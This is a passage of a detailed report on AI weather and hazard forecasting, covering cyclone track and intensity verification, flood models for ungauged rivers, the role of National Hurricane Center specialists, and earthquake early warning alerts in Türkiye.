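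US agencies supply the intensity data for every ocean, which keeps the definition of wind speed consistent. But the same referee asked for a discussion of data quality outside US waters and noted that rainfall still needs work. Alet and colleagues left out their results on the distance from a storm's centre to its strongest winds because there were too few observations to judge them. Another referee pointed out that this distance matters for storm surge.

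### Tests by other groups

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested AI ensembles on 178 cyclones that reached hurricane strength. They scored how much probability each ensemble placed near the storm's observed position, rather than the error of the average track. The average can mislead when an ensemble splits. For Typhoon Bualoi in 2025, the members of ECMWF's ensemble separated into several clusters that no single average track could represent.

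| Test period | AI ensemble | Storms on which it beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 (106 storms) | FourCastNet 3, from Nvidia | 58% |
| 2021–2023 (106 storms) | GenCast | 68% |
| 2025 (41 storms) | GenCast, operational version | 78% |
| 2025 (41 storms) | WeatherNext 2 | about 90% |

The two periods involve different storms and different versions of ECMWF's ensemble, so the higher percentages in 2025 do not by themselves show that AI models improved.

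In the 2025 test, both AI models underestimated the strongest winds, and their ensembles had calibration errors. This is consistent with the *Nature* paper's intensity results because Chalumeau and colleagues read the wind from the models' ordinary weather maps, whereas WeatherNext Cyclones has a separate output for a storm's maximum wind, trained on storm records. The 2025 test also covers only known storms, with one forecast for each, so it does not measure how often the models forecast cyclones that never form.

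Gomez and colleagues also included weaker systems in their comparison. For the 2023 storms, a version of WeatherNext Cyclones had the lowest track errors at most lead times and predicted intensity much better than most other models. GenCast matched ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on track. But GEFS, the US physics-based ensemble, was still among the best systems overall, so the results do not show that AI has overtaken physics-based models in general for cyclones.

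They also reported how many cases each model covered, and only ECMWF's AIFS had usable forecasts for more than half. Gomez and colleagues score each model only on the storms it predicted, so the set of storms differs between models, and the score of a model that loses track of weak systems may leave out some of the hardest cases. The *Nature* paper compares all the models on the same storms but excludes any storm that one of them missed. With either method, a weather service needs the share of missed storms as well as the average error.

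### The 2025 season in real time

Google began publishing live forecasts from WeatherNext Cyclones on 12 June 2025, and the National Hurricane Center used them that season. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the model's average track was slightly more accurate than the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours ahead in the Atlantic, and that it was more accurate from 48 to 120 hours ahead in the eastern Pacific. The official forecasters could see the model's output, so the two sets of forecasts were not independent.

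The model's intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official forecast in the Atlantic. In the eastern Pacific, it was the best single model up to 48 hours ahead, but HAFS did better from 60 hours onward. The model's advantage over regional models in the 2023–2024 test therefore did not fully hold there in 2025. One season is too short to tell whether this was chance.

The model was unavailable early in the trial, so the comparison omits the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific. Two of the report's four authors also co-wrote the *Nature* paper, but the Hurricane Center scores all the models in its comparison on the same set of forecasts.

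A fault outside the neural network also weakened forecasts during the live season. WeatherNext Cyclones produces maps, and a separate program called a *tracker* reads the storm's position, wind and size from them. The original tracker averaged values around the centre, which smoothed them. On 25 September, Google replaced it with one that reads the values at the centre. According to Alet and colleagues, this noticeably improved intensity forecasts and greatly improved size forecasts, with no change to the network. Until then, forecasters had been using a weaker product than the one in the paper's main results. A test on past events can miss such a difference if it uses a later version of the software than forecasters have.

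A second season gives some support to the intensity results. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), an article from a Miami television station, reports that the model's intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones through 6 September 2026. HCCA, which blends several models according to their past errors, performed best.

### Good tracks but weak storms

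Verification found a much larger fault in ECMWF's AI model, AIFS. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that AIFS predicted hurricane tracks better than ECMWF's physics-based model in the 2025 season but showed no skill in predicting intensity. In hurricane verification, "no skill" means doing no better than a simple formula based on the storm's recent behaviour and the history of past storms.

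*AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) measured the fault on 70 storms from 2025 and built a correction for it. The table shows average errors in maximum wind speed, in knots, for forecasts from 12 hours to seven days ahead. *Rapid intensification* means a rise of at least 30 knots in 24 hours.

| Cases | AIFS | Corrected AIFS | WeatherNext Cyclones | Official US forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
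| All oceans | 28.9 | 10.8 | 10.2 | – |
| North Atlantic and eastern Pacific | 35.3 | 11.0 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Rapid intensification, same two regions | 71.1 | 20.9 | 23.8 | 20.1 |

Across all oceans, the wind speed forecasts were on average 28.8 knots too low. The average error in either direction was 28.9 knots, so nearly all of the error came from forecasts that were too weak. Typhoon Fung-Wong peaked near 115 knots, but the uncorrected model never forecast more than a tropical storm, with winds below 64 knots. A forecaster who trusted the model because it predicted storm tracks well could have badly underestimated the danger.

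One of the two main reasons for the weak winds is the coarse grid. AIFS uses boxes about 28 kilometres wide, while a cyclone's strongest winds blow in a narrow ring around its centre. If a 10-kilometre band of 120-knot wind crosses a box where the wind is otherwise 60 knots, the average for the box is about 81 knots, so even a perfect prediction of that average misses the peak.

The other reason is that training pulls a single forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes, as with record heat. If a storm is equally likely to bring 120-knot winds to either of two towns and 40-knot winds to the other, the forecast that scores best in training is 80 knots for both, even though one town is certain to get 120. The storm's position is less certain in longer-range forecasts, so the averaging spreads out its core more.

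The training data add to the problem because ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. More training does not necessarily help either. In *Watch an AI Weather Model Learn (and Unlearn) Tropical Cyclones*, Baiman, Mahesh and Barnes (2026) saved copies of another AI model at every stage of its training. For some storms, they found evidence that the model learned information about intensity and later lost it.

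Physics-based models can also make cyclones too weak. ECMWF's had little or no intensity skill in the Hurricane Center's 2025 results. WeatherNext Cyclones uses grid boxes as wide as those of AIFS, but it was trained on records of real storms to predict maximum wind directly. Alet and colleagues found that these direct predictions were consistently better on intensity than winds estimated from the same model's weather maps. Google DeepMind says it is still an open question why the model predicts so well from such coarse data.

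Allen and colleagues left AIFS unchanged and trained a second, much smaller system to predict its errors. This system uses the forecast's wind, temperature and humidity around the storm to correct the predicted maximum wind and central pressure. They trained it on storms from 2016–2024 and kept those from 2025 for testing. An AI coding agent, Claude Fable 5, designed and built the system in a few hours under one scientist's direction, and the researchers checked the results. If corrections can now be built this quickly, testing them is likely to take longer than building them.

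The main results used storm positions and strengths that analysts had refined after each storm, which is another possible source of leakage. When Allen and colleagues used the estimates available in real time instead, the error rose by at most 0.3 knots. Rapid intensification is a bigger problem. In those cases the corrected forecasts were still 19.5 knots too low on average, compared with 23.0 for WeatherNext Cyclones and 19.7 for the official forecasts. The correction also changes only two numbers for each storm, not the weather map, so a surge model that took its winds from the map would still receive a weak cyclone.

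In *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) report a slightly higher error after correction, about 23 knots, for rapid intensification. The evidence for the correction so far comes mainly from past events. The team plans to run it in real time, stress-test it and evaluate it with specialist forecasters, for example at Météo-France.

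### Rivers without gauges

Flood models face a different problem, because many rivers have no gauge to supply training data or to check a forecast. Google trains one model on data from thousands of gauged rivers. For each river, the model receives the weather and a description of the basin, such as its size, slope and soil. It learns how different kinds of basin turn rain into river flow, and it keeps track of earlier weather because more rain runs off wet ground than dry ground. It can then estimate the flow of an ungauged river from the weather and the description of its basin.

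To test how well a model predicts floods on rivers without gauges, developers leave some gauges out of its training and treat those rivers as ungauged. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) used records from 5,680 gauges to test an AI model on places and years it had not seen. The model's forecasts of extreme floods up to five days ahead were about as reliable as same-day estimates from GloFAS, the European Union's global flood forecasting system, or more reliable.

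Leakage is possible here too. Two gauges on the same river measure much of the same water, so hiding one from the model is an easy test. A stricter test hides whole basins or regions. Even then, every test river has a gauge, and rivers with gauges may differ from those without. Countries with few river gauges often have few rain gauges as well, so the model's rainfall input may be worse there. A model that forecasts river flow well may also be unable to predict which streets will flood.

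National services can do some of this testing on their own rivers. WMO has carried out a pilot study of AI river forecasts with Google and the national services of the Czech Republic, Nigeria, Uruguay and Viet Nam, countries chosen to cover different geographies and climates. According to its overview, the pilot was meant to find out how such methods could complement national forecasts. The overview gives no accuracy figures, so services in other countries cannot yet judge from the pilot whether the model would improve on their own forecasts.

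A short pilot also includes too few rare floods to measure a model's hit rate precisely. Suppose a service tests a model for three years at 20 gauges, each with a one-in-ten chance of a flood in any year. It should expect about six floods. If six occur and the model predicts four, its hit rate is 67%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 22% to 96%. That range assumes the floods are independent. If one storm caused several of them, the uncertainty would be greater.

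### Local tests where observations are scarce

A warning service should not rely on a model's global average error, because the error can be much larger in one region. Wind forecasts from the corrected AIFS were 1.9 knots too low on average across all oceans but 9.7 knots too low in the Southern Hemisphere, where those from WeatherNext Cyclones were 11.0 knots too low. A forecaster in Madagascar or Fiji would want to know this before comparing either model's forecasts with a warning threshold.

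Where observations are sparse, the reanalysis may also be wrong. A model trained on it can learn the same errors and still score well when tested against it. The best check is to compare the model with readings from a local station or gauge that were not used in the training or the reanalysis, but the places that most need this check often have the fewest instruments.

WMO is running several pilots to help with this. In Malawi, forecasters run Bris, a high-resolution AI model from the Norwegian Meteorological Institute, using an ECMWF package of tools for making forecasts locally. They can compare its forecasts with their existing ones and judge whether Bris is accurate and useful enough for early warnings. A project in West Africa, where radar coverage is limited, uses satellite data to predict rain over the next few hours.

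WMO's expert bodies are developing common rules for comparing AI, physics-based and hybrid models through the Weather Prediction Model Intercomparison Project. In *Forecasting the Future*, Jean, Pappenberger and colleagues (2025) say that AI models raise new questions about robustness, fairness across regions and physical consistency. One test of physical consistency is whether a model's cyclones have lower central pressure when their winds are stronger. Chalumeau and colleagues found a correlation between wind speed and central pressure of −0.83 in WeatherNext 2 and −0.84 in GenCast, close to the −0.88 in ECMWF's operational analysis. The models' storms were still too weak, so passing a consistency check does not make a model's wind speeds safe to use in a warning.

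Jean and colleagues note that the pilots have not yet established how many observations a high-resolution local AI system needs, or under what conditions a model that works well in one region can be used in another. For now, a service that adopts a model from elsewhere has to test whether it works locally, ideally by running it alongside existing forecasts for at least one full storm or flood season.

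## What human forecasters add to AI forecasts

A season-long trial can show how accurate a model usually is, but someone still has to judge whether it is right about the storm approaching now. At the US National Hurricane Center, hurricane specialists make that judgment. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett argues that without experts in the loop, "lives and property would be at greater risk". The center publishes the errors of its own forecasts alongside those of the models, so anyone can check part of his claim.

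### What effective oversight requires

*Effective oversight* means that a person can notice when a machine's output is wrong and correct it before it does harm. That takes four things:

- Independent information, such as a measurement that did not come from the model. Someone who sees only the model's forecast can judge little more than whether it looks plausible.
- Enough time to compare the output with that information.
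- The competence to interpret both, including knowledge of how the model tends to fail.
- The authority to override the output.

All four appear in some form in the general framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). The paper applies the framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but not to weather.

*Formal sign-off* requires only that a person approve the output. Suppose one duty officer must approve 60 automated flood warnings an hour, without gauge readings, for a manager who expects the warnings to go out. The warning service could truthfully claim to have a human in the loop, but the officer would catch few errors. Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements create an illusion of control, because they make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

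Even a well-equipped overseer can trust the machine too readily, which is known as automation bias. Forecasters who rarely work without the machine may also gradually get worse at forecasting, and so at spotting its mistakes. Research on automation in other fields gives reason to worry about both problems. According to Gaube and colleagues, people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs make the problem worse.

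There seems to be no direct evidence of either problem among hurricane forecasters. To measure automation bias, researchers could slip faulty guidance into a training exercise and count how often forecasters followed it. To measure loss of skill, they would need the same people to forecast without AI at intervals over several years. Skills have had little time to fade, because the Hurricane Center has used AI models in operations only since late June 2025, according to its operations chief, Dan Brown, in an AFP article carried by eNCA.

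People can also do more than catch errors. Gaube and colleagues use *synergy* to mean that a person and an AI system together do better than either alone. Claiming that forecasters improve AI forecasts means claiming synergy, which is a demanding standard.

### How a specialist makes a forecast

The Hurricane Center issues a forecast for each storm every six hours. Each forecast starts from a time three hours before it is issued. The specialist first works out what the storm is doing now. Satellites show its shape and position. Aircraft also fly into some storms and release *dropsondes*, instruments that measure the air as they fall.

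These measurements often disagree. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 26* (2025) describes a flight on 27 October in which the aircraft measured winds of 161 knots at its altitude, which implied about 145 knots at the surface. A dropsonde in the wall of cloud around the eye implied 155 knots. The specialist has to settle on one figure as the starting point for the forecast.

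Specialists next review the guidance, which is the forecasters' word for model output. If a model run misses the deadline, an adjusted earlier run replaces it. Specialists look at individual models and at *consensus* forecasts, which combine several models and sometimes give more weight to those with smaller past errors. They also look at how much the ensemble members differ.

Hogsett says that AI and physics-based models make different types of error, which is useful to forecasters. Agreement between the two kinds is more reassuring than agreement between two similar models. However, they are not fully independent, because most AI models still rely on physics-based ones for their training data and starting analysis.

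The specialist then chooses a track and an intensity, compares them with the previous official forecast, and usually changes that forecast gradually. The specialist explains the reasoning in a written *forecast discussion*. The centre's forecasts serve nearly 30 countries.

Aircraft measurements can reach AI models through the analysis from which the models start, so Brown is only partly right to defend the specialist's role on the ground that an algorithm does not look at live aircraft and satellite data. But the analysis can lose much of the detail. ECMWF's *Newsletter #186* describes problems with Melissa even though aircraft and dropsondes had observed the storm well, and raises the possibility that the storm was too small for the centre's system to handle properly. A specialist who reads 155 knots from a dropsonde may therefore have information that the model lacks.

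The specialists have independent information, up to three hours, and the authority to depart from any model. Their competence with AI models is harder to judge. WUSF (2025), a Florida public broadcaster, points out that they are used to physics-based models and to data on wind, pressure, humidity and sea temperature. Hogsett says research is still under way to help forecasters understand why an AI model produced a particular answer.

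### The forecast for Hurricane Melissa

Melissa became a tropical storm on 21 October 2025. The winds steering it were weak, and the models' forecasts of its path differed widely. According to Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center* (2026), traditional models alternated between predicting a weak storm hitting Haiti and a stronger one heading for Jamaica.

On 23 October, nearly five days before Melissa made landfall, the specialist on duty at the National Hurricane Center had to decide whether to forecast a sudden strengthening. The storm was broad and lopsided, and would probably need at least a day to straighten up before it could draw energy from the very warm sea. But the intensity guidance strongly favoured rapid intensification, and all 50 members of Google's ensemble predicted a major hurricane (Category 3 or higher on the five-point US wind scale).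 The specialist decided to "follow suit" and forecast a rapid rise to Category 4, beginning 36 hours later.

The fifty members of an ensemble come from the same model and share its flaws, so they are not independent forecasts. In this case, the other intensity guidance agreed with the ensemble, and the specialist used the storm's structure to judge when the strengthening would start. This looks more like informed reliance than automation bias, though the correct forecast alone does not prove that.

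By 25 October the main uncertainty was how fast the hurricane would move. Some members of Google's ensemble still had it over Jamaica four days later, while others already had it north-east of Cuba. The specialist at the National Hurricane Center kept the official track towards the eastern side of the guidance, giving weight to the AI models from Google and ECMWF because they had forecast tracks best that season. ECMWF's AI model forecast intensity very poorly, and the official intensity forecast did not follow it.

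The table compares Reinhart's account of the official forecasts in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* with Google DeepMind's later account of its model.

| Time before landfall | Official forecast | Google's model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | Category 4 over western Jamaica, with winds of 125 knots | Category 5 landfall in Jamaica, 80% confidence |
| 4 days | Major hurricane over western Jamaica, with a position error of 20 km | – |
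| About 3 days | Category 5 landfall in Jamaica | Category 5 landfall in Jamaica, nearly 100% confidence |

Melissa had winds of 40 knots when the centre issued the five-day forecast. It was a Category 1 hurricane when the centre first forecast that it would reach Category 5, a forecast the centre had never made for a storm that weak. Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October with winds of about 160 knots, matching the strongest Atlantic landfall on record. The centre's final report puts the death toll at 95, according to WeatherNation's *Anniversary*. Reinhart's preliminary figures include 45 deaths and $8.8 billion in damage in Jamaica.

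Google's account suggests that its model predicted Category 5 about two days before the official forecast did, but one storm cannot show whether 80% was the right probability. Over the storm as a whole, the official intensity forecasts had smaller average errors than all the guidance, including Google's model, up to four days ahead. Reinhart ranks Google's track forecasts as equal to or slightly better than the official ones.

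AI guidance plausibly improved the official forecast, but nobody made a parallel official forecast without it for comparison. *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) credits both AI ensembles and improved regional physics-based models with giving forecasters the confidence to predict stronger storms. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) also reports that Google's model gave them extra confidence when forecasting Melissa. Evan Thompson, the head of Jamaica's weather service, told Google that early evacuation and better preparation save lives, but Google DeepMind gives no estimate of how many lives the earlier forecast saved. Hogsett and Google both cautioned against judging the model on a single storm, according to KION, a Californian broadcaster.

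### Official track forecasts compared with Google's model

Hogsett says that over many storms the official forecast is the most skilful and consistent, "surpassing any individual model forecast". The 2025 results contradict him on storm tracks. In the Hurricane Center's comparison, Google's model had a smaller average track error than the official forecast in 13 of 16 combinations of ocean and lead time. The table, calculated from Cangialosi and colleagues' full report, shows average track errors in kilometres.

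| Lead time | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, Google | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 58 | 49 | 51 | 51 |
| 48 hours | 91 | 77 | 76 | 72 |
| 72 hours | 151 | 123 | 97 | 84 |
| 96 hours | 211 | 207 | 144 | 105 |
| 120 hours | 312 | 321 | 207 | 162 |

Google's errors in the Atlantic were 15–18% smaller from 24 to 72 hours ahead, though the full report describes its lead there as slight. In the eastern Pacific, its errors were 27% smaller at four days and 22% smaller at five. The five-day figures come from only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, many of them for the same storms, so a few unusual storms could have changed those figures considerably.

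All these results use the version of the model that was available before the deadline, so a specialist who copied Google's track every time would have matched its accuracy. There was therefore no synergy in track forecasts at most lead times. Nobody could have known this at the start of the season, and caution about a new model was reasonable. Still, the results suggest that forecasters relied on the model too little, which is the opposite of automation bias.

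Specialists did better against the older automatic methods. In the Atlantic, their track errors were smaller than those of the HCCA blend at every lead time except five days, though the difference was negligible for the first day. Some of the Hurricane Center's blends are now harder to beat because it added Google's model to them in 2026.

*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that Google's model still beat the official track forecast at long lead times in the second season, by up to 30% at five days. The figures run through 6 September 2026 and come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center.

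### Accuracy and consistency

The main defence of the official forecast is that forecasters deliberately give up some accuracy to keep it steady. A model's predicted track can shift one way in the morning and back in the afternoon. An official who ordered an evacuation based on the morning run would look foolish by the afternoon, and might find it harder to persuade people next time. Forecasters therefore wait to see whether a shift lasts before they follow it fully.

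Suppose a new model run moves the expected landfall 200 km east, and the specialist moves the official forecast half the remaining distance at each update. If the shift is real, the official forecast is 100 km behind after the first update, 50 km after the second and 25 km after the third, 12 hours later. If the next run swings back, the official forecast has moved only 100 km in the wrong direction instead of 200. Whether moving gradually is better than adopting the new run at once depends on how often a large shift turns out to be real.

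Cangialosi and colleagues found that the specialists' official track forecasts for four and five days ahead in 2023–2025 were more accurate than those of older models and changed less from one update to the next. This held in both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, against the main US, European and British models and HCCA. The comparison leaves out Google's model, the one for which the trade-off between accuracy and consistency matters.

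In September 2026, Hurricane Lowell shifted well to the east in the three days before its closest approach to Hawaii, suddenly exposing Kauaʻi and Niʻihau to a possible direct hit. Lowry presents the storm as a showcase for the centre's consistency. He reports that Google's model at first jumped about much more than the official forecast, but had substantially smaller errors overall. Track errors can't show which forecast would have led to better decisions on Kauaʻi.

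Consistency helps people plan an evacuation, but two further points weaken it as a defence of smoothing. First, deliberate smoothing makes the official forecast predictable. Anyone who has seen the model's track move 200 km east can guess that the official forecast will keep moving east, so the official forecast leaves out some of what the forecasters know. Second, smoothing does not require a person. A simple program could average Google's last few runs, and nobody has yet published a comparison between the official track and such an average.

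It is also unclear how much of the 30% gap comes from smoothing. Some of it may come from giving too much weight to less accurate models.

### Forecasts of storm strength

The case for human forecasters is stronger for intensity. In the eastern Pacific in 2025, the official wind forecasts had smaller errors than Google's at every lead time (for example, 10.5 knots against 12.9 at three days), while in the Atlantic the errors were about the same. But the best automatic blends did about as well as the official forecasts in the eastern Pacific, so a formula could have provided much of the same improvement over Google's model.

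Specialists appear to do best when a storm strengthens rapidly. The Hurricane Center measures this with the *critical success index*:

Critical success index = hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms)

For the river in the earlier example, with 8 hits, 2 misses and 12 false alarms, the index would be 8/22, or 36%. Cangialosi and colleagues report in their preview that, for the Atlantic storms of 2025 that intensified rapidly, the official forecasts had a higher hit rate and a higher index than all the real-time models, including Google's.

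This test covers only storms that did intensify rapidly at some point, so it leaves out false alarms for storms that never did. A forecaster who predicted rapid intensification too readily would therefore score too well, a problem related to the forecaster's dilemma. Such a test can miss cases like Jerry, a 2025 Atlantic storm that did not strengthen as the centre had predicted.

A second comparison largely avoids the problem by including cases in which rapid intensification was forecast or under way. From 2023 to 2025, the official Atlantic forecasts had smaller errors than the models at almost every lead time. In the eastern Pacific, they were among the best up to 36 hours ahead, but some blends and regional models did better after that. Google's model went live only in June 2025, so the three years of results provide little evidence about whether specialists improve on it.

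### The study of forecasters' written discussions

In *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions*, Azizi, Tam and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what forecasters know by using their writing as data. They trained neural networks to predict how much a storm's wind would change in 24 hours. One set of networks received 13 numbers about the storm and its surroundings, such as current wind speed and humidity. Another set also received the text of the Hurricane Center's discussion, without the table of official forecasts at the end.

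The researchers trained the networks on storms from 2002–2019, made design choices using storms from 2020–2021, and tested the networks on 1,150 cases from 66 storms in 2022–2023. Adding the discussions reduced the average wind error by 10%, from 9.89 to 8.90 knots. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement was 0.32 to 1.70 knots, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

The result shows that the discussions contain useful information that the 13 numbers lack. It does not show that human forecasters beat current AI, because the study did not include a model such as Google's, which is stronger than a network with 13 inputs.

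It is also unclear whether the useful information came from human judgement. The centre issued the discussions at least three hours after the time the numbers applied to, and forecasters could have learned something new about the storm in between. Forecasters also describe the model guidance in their discussions and sometimes state the official intensity forecast in a sentence that remains after the table is removed. The text may therefore have passed on the output of other models.

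Azizi and colleagues looked for signs of personal judgement by separating out discussions with phrases such as "I think". The improvement was not confined to these discussions, and if anything the text made predictions worse in this small group, though the result was too uncertain to support a conclusion. When they removed sentences with words about intensity, such as "weaken", the networks that used only text became much less accurate. Hiding the numbers in the text hardly changed accuracy. This suggests that the networks relied on the forecasters' wording, which could reflect a specialist's insight or just summarise the guidance.

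The official forecast was still more accurate than the networks with text, with an average error of 7.69 knots against 8.97 on the same cases. Those storms came before Google's model went live, so the result does not show that the official forecast is more accurate than current AI. In the Atlantic in 2025, the 24-hour errors were almost identical, at 9.3 knots for the official forecast and 9.4 for Google's model.

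A more informative study would add the discussions to a current AI model's forecasts of storms that occurred after its training. It would also give the model every observation that was available when the specialist wrote each discussion.

### Which contributions are measured

| Human contribution | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Forecasting wind strength | Measured. Better than Google's model in the eastern Pacific in 2025, about level in the Atlantic. |
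| Recognising rapid intensification | Measured, but the comparison that includes Google's model leaves out some false alarms. |
| Keeping forecasts steady | Measured against older models. Only examples such as Lowell against Google's. |
| Estimating the chance that a storm will form | Measured, but without a comparison with AI. |
| Deciding where aircraft should fly | Asserted. |
| Catching an AI model's errors | Asserted. |
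| Helping people make better decisions | Asserted. |

Specialists use judgement to estimate the chance that a storm will form, in steps of 10%. In 2025, their two-day estimates were generally well calibrated in both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. Their seven-day estimates tended to be too low, mainly at the lower probabilities in the Atlantic and over much of the range in the eastern Pacific. An AI ensemble could produce the same kind of probability, so its estimates would be fairly easy to compare directly with the specialists'.

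The choice of where to send aircraft could matter even if AI models become better than people at everything else, because it affects the data the models receive. In September 2025, Humberto and the system that became Imelda were so close together that each could affect the other's path. For the first time, the Hurricane Center had a jet circle both on the same flight to collect more data for the models. Reinhart presents this as a solution to the difficult forecast but does not estimate how much it reduced the error, and official track errors for Imelda were still unusually large.

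The case for human oversight depends mostly on forecasters catching the AI's errors. The Hurricane Center could measure how well they do this from its own archive. It could find the forecasts in which a specialist departed substantially from Google's model, then count how often each was closer to what happened.

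## Automatic alerts that leave no time for human review

A hurricane specialist has up to three hours to question a model's forecast, but an earthquake alert is useful only if it arrives within seconds. People can set the software's rules beforehand and study its mistakes afterwards, but they can't approve each alert.

### What a reviewer would cost

An earthquake sends out fast, weak waves at about 6 kilometres a second and slower, damaging waves at about 3.5. In a town 70 km away, the fast waves arrive after about 12 seconds and the damaging ones after 20. A sensor in the town could therefore give residents at most 8 seconds of warning, minus the time needed to recognise the earthquake and deliver the alert.

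A network of sensors can do better, because those nearest the epicentre detect the earthquake first and a phone message travels much faster than any seismic wave. For a shallow earthquake, the warning time in seconds is roughly

Warning time = (distance in km ÷ 3.5) − delay

The delay is the time from the start of the earthquake to the arrival of the alert. Each extra second adds 3.5 km to the radius within which people get no warning. The table compares a fast and a slow automatic alert, each with and without a 20-second check by a person.

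| Delay | Radius with no warning | Warning at 70 km | Warning at 150 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s, automatic | 21 km | 14 s | 37 s |
| 16 s, automatic | 56 km | 4 s | 27 s |
| 26 s, with review | 91 km | none | 17 s |
| 36 s, with review | 126 km | none | 7 s |

The people who would lose their warning to the review are those closest to the epicentre, where the shaking is usually strongest.

### How the software detects an earthquake

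*Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's earthquake alert system works. When an Android phone is plugged in and lying still, it uses its accelerometer to detect sudden movement, then sends the readings and its approximate location to Google's servers. A slammed door can shake one phone, so the servers check whether readings from many phones fit an earthquake at a particular place and time. If the fit is good enough, the servers estimate the magnitude and the area that will shake, and update both estimates as more phones send readings.

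Google's system sends alerts when it estimates that an earthquake's magnitude, or size, is above 4.5. The alert a phone gets depends on the predicted intensity, which is the strength of the shaking at its location. Where the predicted intensity is 5 (moderate) or more, phones get "Take Action", which fills the screen and sounds a loud alarm even on Do Not Disturb. Where it is 3 (weak) or 4, they get "Be Aware", an ordinary notification.

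ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey (USGS) system for California, Oregon and Washington, relies mainly on seismometers. It has nearly 1,700 stations in those states and also takes data from neighbours such as Nevada (Graff, 2025, *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*). *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (2026) names its three main programs. EPIC locates the earthquake from the first waves, treating it as a single point. FinDer estimates how much of the fault has broken, and GFAST-PGD uses satellite positioning to measure how far the ground has moved. The alerts reach phones through the government's emergency alert system, the MyShake app and the phones' own operating systems.

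Neither system appears to use machine learning to detect an earthquake or decide on an alert. Mousavi and colleagues mention no trained model in the steps above. Matias and Brandt include the phone alerts in Google's AI work, but refer only to "algorithms". ShakeAlert's three programs use formulas and templates that seismologists wrote in advance. The alerts still show what oversight can mean for any system that acts this fast.

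### The Marmara earthquake of April 2025

The most detailed evaluation of the Android alerts covers the magnitude 6.2 earthquake that struck under the Sea of Marmara, near Istanbul, on 23 April 2025. Within 30 km of the epicentre there were two seismic stations, but 560 phones detected the shaking. Mousavi and colleagues list the system's successive estimates:

| Seconds after the start | Estimated magnitude | Radius of "Be Aware" area | Radius of "Take Action" area |
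|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 4.8 | 70 km | 0 km |
| 8.9 | 5.0 | 92 km | 10 km |
| 12.7 | 5.8 | 329 km | 28 km |
| 17.1 | 6.0 | 365 km | 29 km |

More than 16 million phones received an alert. About 90% of the people in the shaken area, some 36 million, lived where a "Be Aware" alert arrived in time, and 9% lived where none arrived. Only about 1% of the alerted population lived outside the shaken area. The population percentages count all residents, including those without an Android phone. The median warning was 56 seconds, but Istanbul got only about 5 seconds.

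About 8 million people experienced shaking of intensity 5 or more, but 99% of them lived where the louder "Take Action" alert did not arrive. For the other 1%, it came 7 to 18 seconds after the stronger shaking. The system's highest magnitude estimate was only slightly too low, but that error kept most of the "Take Action" area offshore.

Most of these people had already received "Be Aware", and the earthquake struck at 12:49 p.m. Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that this notification would not have woken many people at night. The 90% in their summary is therefore a poor guide to how the system would perform in a dangerous earthquake at night.

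Google's own figures for the event have also changed. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) put the first alert at 8.0 seconds and the number of alerts at over 11 million.

### What users reported

Each alert came with a short survey, and 67,056 people reported when theirs had arrived. About 51% said before the shaking, 27% during it and 23% afterwards. Within 50 km of the epicentre, most got the alert during or after the shaking. Overall, 92% rated the alert extremely or somewhat useful.

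Mousavi and colleagues report that 46% of responses were "active", but this includes sharing the alert with others (25%). Only 21% of responses were to drop, cover and hold on. A further 36% were passive, such as waiting or looking for information, and 18% were to do nothing. People who got the alert before the shaking were more likely to respond actively, but the association was weak (0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1). Timing was more closely associated with whether people would trust future alerts (0.21).

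The survey went only to people who had received an alert, and they chose whether to answer. It therefore does not cover people the system missed. A much smaller USGS questionnaire was also open to people without an alert, but only 55 answered it.

The worldwide results have the same gap. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month over three years. Of the people who gave feedback on an alert, 85% had felt shaking. Live Science's *Google has turned 2 billion smartphones into a global earthquake warning system* instead presents this as the share of people in an earthquake who got an alert, which would be a hit rate, but the real figure is closer to precision. Live Science also reports that only three of the system's 1,279 alerts up to March 2024 were false. Thunderstorms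 caused two, and a mass notification that made many phones vibrate at once caused the third.

### The underestimate in Türkiye in 2023

On 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-east Türkiye at 4:17 a.m. According to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*, Google's system estimated the magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so even the higher estimate understated the energy released by a factor of more than 20,000.

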